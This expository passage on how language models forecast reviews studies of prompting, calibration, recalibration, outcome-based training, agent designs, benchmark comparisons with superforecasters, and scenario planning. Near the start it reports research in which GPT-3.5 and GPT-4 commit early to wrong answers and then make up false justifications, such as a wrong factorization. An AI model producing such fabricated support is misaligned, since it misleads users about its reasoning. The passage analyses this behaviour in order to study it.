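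Early commitment is clearest on questions with known answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98% of the time. The questions are hard to answer without working them out first, and both models were often wrong.

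They then gave explanations to support their answers. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it doesn't. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false explanations when given them separately, and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. So in most of these cases the models could recognize the error, but had produced a false claim to fit an answer they had already given.

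A tendency to answer "no" could produce the same pattern on the prime-number questions, because "no" was the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the check. It can't explain the pattern on the senator and flight questions, where the models' first, wrong answer was "yes".

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the other two sets. Raising the temperature didn't help. When GPT-4 reasoned first and was still wrong, about 95% of its wrong answers contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning can commit a model to a wrong answer, just as an early "yes" does.

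Both models are old, and today's reasoning models work through a question before they write the first visible word. That should prevent many cases where the first word commits the model to an answer, though not mistakes early in the reasoning. Even so, o3 lost more accuracy than most of the other models with the script prompt in Lu's test.

Commitment may also be harder to notice in a forecast than in arithmetic. The explanation for a 2028 opening can mislead without a false statement like the one about 13 × 745. It could say truthfully that the council has voted the money and the contractor has a good record, but omit that the trams are late. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal the omission. To see what is missing, the shopkeeper could ask separately for an account of how the line came to open in 2029, then compare the two.

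### Thirty-seven additions to one question

Tetlock took part in a broader test of prompts, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025). It compared 38 prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. The questions all resolved in December 2024. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

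The control prompt only asked for a probability. The other 37 prompts added to it or reworded it. To measure each prompt's effect, the researchers subtracted the control's Brier score from that prompt's score for the same model and question. A negative number means the prompt helped. The last column shows the forecasts' average distance from 50%, which was 13.4 percentage points for the control prompt.

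| Prompt | Instruction, in short | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happened, then adjust for this case | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Premortem | Look back from a year ahead, first on a "yes" and then on a "no", and explain each | −0.008 | 15.4 |
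| Hypothetical scenarios | Imagine scenarios with and without the event and consider their effect on the forecast | −0.007 | 14.7 |
| Several reference classes | Estimate rates for different kinds of similar events and weigh them | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start with a prior probability and update it after each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers, assess each and choose the most promising | +0.033 | 17.5 |

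The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so even the best prompt changed the score by only about 6%. Only the two harmful effects were statistically significant.

The researchers corrected for making 37 comparisons, because about two should pass the usual 5% test by luck even if no prompt has any effect. Their table appears to apply that correction twice. For example, the effect of the "base rate first" prompt is 2.07 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if the prompt does nothing) of 0.04 before correction and about 0.25 after it. The table gives 0.25 before and 0.77 after. The evidence for the benefits is therefore somewhat stronger than the table suggests, though they are still not significant.

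A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, did find small significant benefits for the base-rate-first prompt, the frequency prompt and a prompt that asked for a general principle. Unlike the main analysis, it treats all the answers to a prompt as independent, even though the four models answered the same 100 questions. A question on which a prompt helped by chance could therefore count four times.

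The test also put any prompt that relies on thinking at a disadvantage. The models received no news, and GPT-4o's training data ended 14 months before the questions resolved. One question asked whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. Nobody can do much better than a 50% forecast there by imagining scenarios. The premortem prompt had a separate flaw, because it had the models look back from a year ahead on questions that would resolve within weeks. Schoenegger and colleagues' results support the claim that these small additions did little on these questions, but they don't rule out a larger benefit on questions where a model has evidence to work with.

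Both harmful prompts pushed the forecasts further from 50%, which hurts accuracy when the model knows little. That may not fully explain their poor results, because chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, pushed forecasts almost as far (17.2 points) and came out at −0.011. For the Bayesian prompt, the researchers suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the calculation. The other harmful prompt has the model write five answers and keep the most promising one. If the five reflect real uncertainty, keeping only one discards it. The researchers didn't test a prompt that averages the answers.

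Another prompt offered a $100 tip for answering 0% or 100%, falling to nothing for 50%. Taken literally, this rewards extreme forecasts whether or not they are right. The models' forecasts moved only from 13.4 to 16.0 points away from 50%, and the score worsened by an insignificant 0.006.

The hypothetical-scenario prompt comes closest to asking for alternative futures, but the test scored only the final percentage. Nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios or checked whether they covered the main possibilities. A model could write four good accounts of what might happen to the tram, including a risk the shopkeeper had never considered, and its Brier score would not change if its forecast stayed at 40%. The score could also improve even if all the scenarios were versions of the same October opening.

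### Combining the prompts

In a second study, the researchers tested longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1 and o1-mini. One prompt combined base rates, arguments for and against, the premortem, the hypothetical scenarios and the frequency question. It changed the score by −0.009, which wasn't significant. The change was +0.004 for scenarios with the premortem, and zero for base rates with step-by-step reasoning. Schoenegger and colleagues report largely the same effects on the reasoning models.

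The only significant result was a loss of 0.023, from a prompt written by experienced human forecasters. With this prompt, the model has to give odds for the event, propose two or three related statements and, for each one, give new odds assuming it is true. It then makes a final judgement that takes all these odds into account. The prompt resembles a method that works, but it leaves out the step of estimating how likely the related statements are.

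Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tram's contractor goes bankrupt. If that happens, the line has a 4% chance of opening on time, and otherwise 44%. The overall chance is

0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.40.

Without the 10%, nobody can tell how much weight to give the 4%. A model that averages its first estimate of 40% with the 4% gets 22%, even though it has no new information about the tram. The study doesn't show that the models made this mistake, but a prompt that asks for scenarios should also ask for their probabilities.

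### A base rate has to be the right one

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024), found that asking for base rates made forecasts worse. It tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events from an internal market where Google employees trade on predictions. A basic prompt scored 0.122, and higher scores are worse. The score was 0.156 when the prompt had the model start from base rates, 0.155 when it had the model consider both sides, and 0.190 when it had the model break the event into steps.

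The researchers trace much of this to PaLM 2's bias towards low probabilities. About three quarters of the events didn't happen, so the bias made the basic prompt's forecasts look skilful. When the researchers asked for a rationale first, the probabilities rose and the score got worse. When they reworded each event as its opposite, PaLM 2 gave an average of 25% to the events and 60% to their opposites, although the two should add up to 100%.

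To remove the advantage of saying "no", Pratt and colleagues averaged the scores for events that happened and events that didn't, giving both groups equal weight. The basic prompt then scored 0.196 and the base-rate prompt 0.254, the worst score of any prompt. But this weighted score isn't a proper scoring rule, and it rewards prompts that raise every probability. If a quarter of the events happen, someone who knows nothing else should say 25% each time, but they would get a better weighted score by saying 50%. The base-rate prompt did badly on both measures, so the bias towards "no" probably isn't the only reason for its poor results.

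One example answer that Lu published shows another problem. The question, opened on 17 September 2024, was whether US authorities would close a recall of liquid egg by 1 October. The recall had begun 79 days earlier. o3's answer put the share of similar recalls that close within about 80 days at 75%, and the share that close within three months at 85%. o3 started from the 85%, made small adjustments and forecast 80%.

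Even if those figures are right, 85% is the wrong starting point, because it applies to a recall on its first day and this one was apparently still open after 79 days. Of every 100 such recalls, 25 would still be open at that stage and 10 of those would close by the three-month mark, so the chance is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The authorities did close the recall in time, so o3's 80% scored 0.04, better than the 0.36 that a forecast of 40% would have scored. But one lucky result doesn't make the reasoning sound. o3 followed the instruction to begin with a base rate, but it counted all recalls instead of only those still open after 79 days.

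The same problem arises with the tram line. If 40% of lines open on schedule, that rate applies to a line at the start of construction. A line that has no trams six months before its opening date should be compared with other lines that had none at that point, and far fewer of those will have opened on time.

### Newer models

Prompts of this kind don't seem to have become more useful as models have improved. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces a forecasting test called Prophet Arena and compares its default prompt with one that gives the model a structure for its reasoning. The difference was insignificant for every model. With GPT-5, the structured prompt changed the Brier score by −0.0012 at the high reasoning setting and +0.0011 at medium. This may be because a model that already reasons at length does much of this structuring unprompted.

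The closest thing to a replication on models of 2026 is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of economic studies, such as how much a policy changed people's behaviour. Besides using their original prompt, the researchers asked the models in one prompt to consider a reference class from the relevant literature, and in another to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither addition improved accuracy consistently across the models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

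These forecasts were of quantities and were scored by their squared distance from the result, so a good set of scenarios could improve the score only by improving the forecast. Suppose a job-training scheme has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of raising employment by ten percentage points. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, four points. A model that describes both possibilities and answers "four" gets the same score as one that predicts a four-point rise without accounting for possible failure. An official deciding whether to pay for the scheme would learn much more from the first model.

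## Forecasting agents whose stated probabilities are too cautious

The prompts in these tests changed how a model reasons, but a model can also reason well and then state a probability that doesn't follow. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four possible cases. All come from a forecasting agent, a language model with tools for searching and reading web pages. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used pages saved in October 2025.

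One question was whether New York's mayoral election that November would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It called this result "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

Schwarz thinks the agent reached the right conclusion and then backed away from it. The agent's calculation did support a higher forecast, but not by itself a very high one. Its estimate of 1.22 was only 3% above the threshold, so if the true ratio was equally likely to be above or below that estimate, the chance of exceeding the threshold was a little over half. A forecast of 55% would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.56. The actual ratio was at least 1.8, so the agent's estimate was also too low.

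In two other cases, the agent gave an 8% chance that a ceasefire resolution would pass the UN Security Council without an American veto, and a 10% chance of confirmed direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments. Both happened, and the agent had described how each could come about. In the fourth case, the agent was too confident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and the peso fell by about 5%. Its reasoning was one-sided, with seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that held it up.

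By giving a forecast of 8%, this agent was nearly certain that nothing would change, whereas Cleo's 45% for rainy days was too close to 50%. Both are forms of caution, but correcting them means moving this agent's forecasts toward 50% and Cleo's away from it.

### How large the error is

The four cases come from a larger test in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). The test has 1,417 yes/no questions about events between October and December 2025, with about 10,000 saved web pages for each question. Agents can research the questions as if it were still October, so researchers can rerun the test without waiting for new events. Four agents received a plain request to research each question and give the most accurate probability they could.

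| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions) | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The last two columns split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + q(1 − q).

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't, so higher is better. The last term depends only on q, the share of events that happened, and is about 0.20 here.

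This limits what better calibration could achieve. Replacing each of the Opus agent's probabilities with the observed frequency of the events it was assigned to would improve the agent's score from 0.131 to 0.126. The typical gap between probability and frequency is √0.005, or about seven percentage points, and some of that is chance. Grok had the smallest calibration error but the worst score, because its forecasts, like Ben's daily 30%, carried less information. For all four agents, lack of information hurt the score far more than miscalibration did.

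The calibration error has no sign, so it can't show whether the agents were too bold or too cautious. Liptay and colleagues plotted stated probabilities against frequencies and report that the leading agents' curves sag. A sagging curve normally lies below the diagonal, which means that events happened less often than the agents stated. If so, the agents on average overestimated the probability of change, the opposite of what happened in New York.

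The average and the examples can point in opposite directions because the examples come from an audit of bad forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives 10% to 300 events. Thirty of them will happen, each with a terrible score of 0.81. An auditor who reads those thirty answers will often find that the agent had named the route by which the event came about, because good answers mention even unlikely routes. So a set of 10% forecasts for events that happened doesn't show that 10% was too low.

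Liptay and colleagues took precautions against this. Expert human forecasters audited 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, including some with the worst scores and some that fell furthest behind a stronger system's. The stronger system hadn't known the outcomes either, so its reasoning showed what someone could have noticed in October. The researchers also reran the agent and kept only the errors it repeated. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts. The researchers list retreating from a good forecast to a more conservative one as one kind of error, but don't report how often it occurred.

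The best example is a Brazilian recycling bill that the lower house had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2025. None of its 17 searches was about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. On a second run, the agent found the summit, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill, but its forecast was still only 35%. The stronger system gave 70%, and the bill passed twelve days before the summit opened. The agent made the opposite error on a strike by Nigerian lecturers, giving it a 72% chance because it treated a union leader's threat as a commitment. No qualifying strike took place.

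All five researchers work at FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and the stronger system is the company's own. The paper declares no competing interests. FutureSearch also ranks its own system first on the next edition of this benchmark and keeps the system's internals private, so nobody else can check what makes it better. Liptay and colleagues concede that the system's lead may partly reflect tuning to these questions. The conflict of interest is a greater concern for the suggestion that the company's product avoids underconfidence than for the underconfidence cases themselves, which anyone can compare with the published outcomes.

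Favoring the status quo too heavily may be a larger problem in fields that change fast. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. These misses aren't independent, since one wrong view of the pace of progress could cause them all.

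### From token probabilities to written percentages

The belief that post-training makes models overconfident comes largely from OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less well calibrated after. OpenAI tested it on multiple-choice exam questions, which weren't about the future. It measured calibration from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which are the model's chances of writing each answer, like the 80% in Laird's Mars example.

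Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, applied a similar measure to small, older models on questions from Metaculus. The models were poorly calibrated, and larger ones weren't consistently better. But in the two families tested both with and without post-training, post-training reduced the error from 0.83 to 0.36 for OLMo-7B and from 0.44 to 0.41 for OLMo-2-7B.

Their measure also has an odd target. It compares the model's confidence with a figure derived from the probability P that human forecasters gave to the true outcome:

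target = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ln(P / 0.5) / ln 2.

When the humans were certain and right, x is 1 but the target is still only 73%, so a model that was also certain and right would count as overconfident.

The models in Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt experiment gave probabilities fairly close to 50%, while the 90% ranges that Qin and Andriushchenko collected were much too narrow. A model can therefore be reasonably calibrated on yes/no questions but overconfident about quantities. Calibration also depends on the evidence available to the model. When Liptay and colleagues replaced the Opus agent's own research with a ready-made summary, its calibration error tripled to 0.015, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.010 to 0.026. They don't know why.

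### Correcting the number afterwards

A developer can leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities with a formula. The usual one, Platt scaling, works on the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln [p / (1 − p)] and logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p).

The developer takes past questions with known outcomes and chooses the values of a and b that make those outcomes most probable. The formula pushes every forecast away from 50% if b is above 1 and towards 50% if b is below 1. It raises all the probabilities if a is positive and lowers them if a is negative.

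Setting b = 1.5 and a = 0 multiplies the logit of each forecast by 1.5. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, so its logit is 0.847. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.271, which corresponds to 78%. Similarly, 30% becomes 22%, 90% becomes 96%, and 50% stays the same. Moving forecasts away from 50% in this way is the right correction for Cleo.

For the agent in Schwarz's post, it would have made every case worse.

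| Event | Stated | With b = 1.5 | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million ballots | 25% | 16% | Yes |
| Ceasefire resolution | 8% | 2.5% | Yes |
| American contact with Venezuela | 10% | 4% | Yes |
| Peso falls at least 8% | 85% | 93% | No |

A positive value of a would have improved the first three forecasts and worsened the peso forecast. It would also have raised every other low forecast, most of which were probably right to be low. The formula uses only the stated probability, so it applies the same correction to a 25% forecast whether that forecast contradicts the accompanying analysis or follows from it.

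Sharpening makes more sense for averages. Suppose two agents start from 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each rightly moves to 70%. Their average is 70%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. A correction with b = 2 also gives 84%. If both agents had read the same article, 70% would already be right and the correction would make the average overconfident. Liptay and colleagues' average of four agents gives weak evidence of this effect. It had better refinement than the Opus agent (0.081 against 0.075) but slightly worse calibration error (0.007 against 0.005).

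The measured gains from recalibration are modest. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that recalibration improved one system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 questions, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Critics objected that nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts and that the system may have found articles published after the events it was forecasting. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found small gains for Kimi K2.5, an open model, and no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

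Recalibration does harm when a and b are fitted to too few questions or to the wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated agent gives 70% to each of twenty events. About one time in nine, 17 or more of them will happen by chance, and a developer who fits b to that record will set it at 2 or higher. Values that suited Kimi may not suit Gemini, and values from a quiet year may not suit a crisis. The damage is small under the Brier score, where moving a correct 70% to 78% worsens the score by 0.007 on average. It is greater under the logarithmic score at the extremes, where b = 1.5 turns a correct 98% into 99.7% and makes the expected penalty about a fifth worse. Murphy's agent limits such losses by never submitting a probability below 2% or above 98%.

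### Rewarding a forecast for what happened

Training on outcomes tries to improve the model's judgement, which recalibration leaves unchanged. The developer collects questions whose answers became known after the model's original training ended, has the model forecast them, and uses a proper scoring rule, such as −(p − y)², as the reward. Turtel and colleagues worked on this approach in *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (2025) and *Future-as-label* (2026). The reward is the program-checked kind described in the account of post-training, with the forecast checked against what actually happened.

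The training signal favours accurate probabilities on average, but it is very noisy. In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that scored better than the others more likely. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model has written 60% in one answer and 90% in another. The 60% answer is better, with an expected penalty of 0.22 against 0.25. But 70% of the time the event happens, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, and training pushes the model towards 90%. In the other 30% of cases, the penalty for the 90% answer is 0.81, which outweighs this push only over many questions.

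The best way to measure the gain is to compare the same model before and after this training, on later questions and with the same search tools. Comparisons between finished systems are weaker evidence. Murphy tested Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains its models on outcomes. It did no better than a simple baseline that repeated market prices and historical rates, and clearly worse than Murphy's own agent, which used an ordinary commercial model. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports live forecasts from September 2026 on FutureX, a test with new questions every week, but the untrained version of its model didn't take part. These results suggest that a trained system with a weaker model or poorer research can still forecast worse than a strong model without such training, but they don't rule out a large gain from training.

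### An agent that writes down what it believes

A forecasting agent may read dozens of pages and lose track of what it found early on. Murphy's agent therefore keeps a short record of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side, and the questions still open. After every search, the model rewrites the record and chooses its next step. It must submit a forecast after at most ten steps, and the final answer is the average of five separate runs.

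In one run, the agent forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its recorded probability began at 50% and dropped to 5% when the agent noted that attempts at renaming usually fail. The probability rose to 65% after the agent found President Trump's order and Google's change to its maps, and it stayed there for seven more steps. Just before submitting, the agent combined two facts it already had, that the site used fixed map images and that someone would have to edit them by hand, and it answered 28%. The name didn't appear in time. The other four runs didn't include this reasoning, so the average was 57%.

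To test the record, Murphy removed it from the agent and kept everything else. The test used 400 questions from ForecastBench and measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

| Model | Without the record | Change with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
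| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

Nearly all the gain came from questions taken from prediction markets, where the agent also received the current market price. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.9 to 84.2, which corresponds to a drop in Brier score from about 0.045 to about 0.025. Repeating the market price scored 81.5, so without the record, the agent's research made its forecasts worse than the price it started with.

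The record also made the separate runs agree more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between runs on a market question fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped both Gemini models and not GPT-5.4. Perhaps an agent that keeps a written probability in view departs from the market price only when it has a reason. That would help on market questions, but not with the tram line, which has no market price.

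Murphy also tried replacing the model's own revisions with a calculation. For each batch of evidence, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical that evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. The program added 0.5 to each rating, took the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied it by a factor α and added the result to the logit of the current probability. Ratings of 8 and 4 would move a forecast from 50% to 65% at α = 1, but only to 56% at α = 0.35, the value that worked best. The evidence needs discounting because many articles repeat the same facts, and counting each at full weight makes the forecast overconfident. Even so, the best version scored 65.7 on 80 questions, compared with 70.4 for the agent that rewrote its record.

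### Where accuracy stands

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

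"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Google DeepMind's system was 0.14, so the data are also consistent with the system being somewhat worse than the superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions, so the institute compares them with the system using a statistical model that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the claim for this reason. Good Judgment has an interest too, because it sells human superforecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

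*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that systems answering ForecastBench's market questions can see the market price. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A system could match the superforecasters on these questions largely by copying the price, though it would have to avoid departing from it for bad reasons.

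Metaculus compared AI with people on the same questions at the same time and hid the human forecasts from the bots. In the spring of 2026, a team of bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier, the bots had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so pooling the bots' forecasts helped.

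On 5 September an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. According to the Hindustan Times, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four start-ups with more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. But together with the other two comparisons, the result makes it hard to argue that leading AI systems forecast much worse than skilled people on such short-range questions.

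### Who thinks of the outcomes

In all these contests, someone other than the forecaster decides which outcomes to ask about. Suppose one forecaster gives the tram line a 40% chance of opening by the end of 2028, 40% for 2029 and 20% for later, and has never considered that the city might cancel it. Another uses the full table, giving those outcomes 40%, 30% and 20%, with 10% for everything else. The city cancels the line. On the question "Will it open by the end of 2028?" both said 40%, so both score 0.16. If we instead add up the squared errors over all four outcomes, the first scores 1.36 and the second 1.10, where lower is better. The first forecaster's omission affects the score only when the question covers all four outcomes.

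The instructions can also supply the alternatives. For yes/no questions, Metaculus has its own bots describe one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes" before they answer. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that a bot would have thought of either scenario without being told to. Multiple-choice questions already list the options. Bots did worst on these relative to the professionals in the spring, scoring 5 points lower, though there were only nine such questions.

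In five minutes, FutureSearch's agent estimated a 7% chance that Americans' respiratory infections would be halved by 2040. Preseen, a rival, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is reassuring about the number, but the other 93% includes both a future in which infections fall by 40% and one in which nothing changes. A health official would plan very differently for the two. The agent suggested asking next about a 25% reduction by 2035 but gave no probability for it.

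Ordinary agents also write little in their rationales about how they might be wrong. Liptay and colleagues had a model rank ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in each rationale. Considering why the forecast might fail ranked among the top three features in 9.5% of the Opus agent's rationales and 37.8% of those by FutureSearch's system. The format probably explains part of the difference, because FutureSearch's system writes to a fixed structure and the agent doesn't. Still, the missing climate summit in the Brazilian case shows that such an omission can harm a forecast, even when the question names the outcome.

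A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that decision makers have to explore many alternatives and learn what would make each more likely. Companies are starting to offer this. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. To test that claim, researchers would need to have a model list the outcomes before anyone else does, then count how often the actual outcome was on the list and check how much probability the model gave it. The rankings on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup don't measure this, or how well a model handles questions that depend on another event happening first.

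## Dividing the future into scenarios: Shell, Tetlock's experts and an automated planner

Company planners were writing sets of alternative futures long before language models existed, mostly without probabilities. The best-known example is from the oil company Shell, whose planning group, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers two families of scenarios in 1972. Oil-producing countries restricted supply in one family, while in the other no crisis came and growth continued. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's leaders had already worked through such a disruption when Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973.

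Wack explained his method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. An earlier set of scenarios had only combined the obvious uncertainties, and managers could do little with it. The 1972 set began with what was already bound to happen. Wack saw the producers' growing reluctance to pump more oil as being like heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which means that towns downstream will flood within days. He also asked what would have to go right for oil to stay plentiful, and counted three miracles: large new finds in every region, producing countries happy to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply.

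A set of scenarios therefore lets an organisation test a plan against several futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues collect the usual requirements from the literature. Each scenario should be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision, and different from what the organisation already expects. The scenarios should also differ from each other in structure, so four versions of the tram line opening in October would count as one scenario.

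### Why planners leave out the probabilities

Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) because readers would then take only the most likely one seriously. A manager who sees 60%, 30% and 10% may prepare for the first and ignore the rest. Some questions also lack a good base rate. The research group Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning for AI policy, points out that there are no past cases of transformative AI from which to estimate humanity's chance of surviving it. The probability of a whole detailed scenario would also be tiny, because each added step lowers it.

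That last difficulty has an easy answer, which is to attach the number to the outcome and leave the story as an illustration. The other two are more serious, but leaving out the probabilities doesn't free anyone from judging them. Suppose the shopkeeper would gain $50,000 by signing a lease now if the tram opens by the end of 2028, and lose $30,000 otherwise. She breaks even when

50,000 × p = 30,000 × (1 − p), so p = 37.5%.

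If she signs, she is acting as though the chance were above 37.5%, even if she has never written down a number. On average, she gains $2,000 if the chance is 40% and loses $10,000 if it is 25%.

Planners often say that the scenarios in a set are equally plausible. If she reads that as "equally likely", her decision depends on how many scenarios the planner wrote. With two scenarios, on time and late, she expects to gain $10,000 and signs. If the planner adds a third, cancelled, she expects to lose about $3,300 and doesn't sign, although nothing about the tram has changed.

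She doesn't need probabilities if some option works in every scenario, such as a lease that starts only when the first tram runs. Scenarios are useful for finding such options. But Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Wack was already judging likelihood, in words, when he described the three miracles.

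Planners also judge likelihood when they choose which scenarios to write. A common method is to write four scenarios by combining two extremes of each of two uncertain factors. Adding factors multiplies the combinations. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law with 486 combinations, whose researchers gave up on combining factors and examined most factors separately. Another study, on risks from AI, had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. Its researchers surveyed experts and used a program to reduce the combinations to four scenarios that matched clusters in the experts' forecasts. The scenarios are therefore only as reliable as those forecasts.

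The embargo made Shell's method famous, but one success can't show how often a set of scenarios includes what actually happens. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning protects people from tunnel vision.

### How imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts worked through accounts of how different outcomes could come about in Canada, where Quebec might secede, and in Japan, and gave each outcome a probability. Imagining a future made them rate it as more likely, and because they had imagined several incompatible futures, their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

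Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes forecast better in his other studies, but they were more vulnerable in the scenario exercises because they could see how each story might come true, while hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory. The exercises didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and sometimes made them worse.

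Suppose a forecaster would have given the four tram outcomes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but after reading a vivid account of each, she gives them 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%, which is close to the first set. So a forecaster who lists every outcome and checks the total can correct much of the error. If she had read only the account of cancellation, she would have had no total to check and would have given it 20% instead of 10%.

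Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. Splitting a description into parts A₁ and A₂ reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so

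s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "the line opens on time" has support 4.

| Description of the alternative | Support | Judged chance that the line isn't on time |
|---|---|---|
| It opens late or never | 6 | 6 / (6 + 4) = 60% |
| The trams arrive late (3), the test runs fail (3), the contractor sues (2), or something else goes wrong (2) | 10 | 10 / (10 + 4) = 71% |

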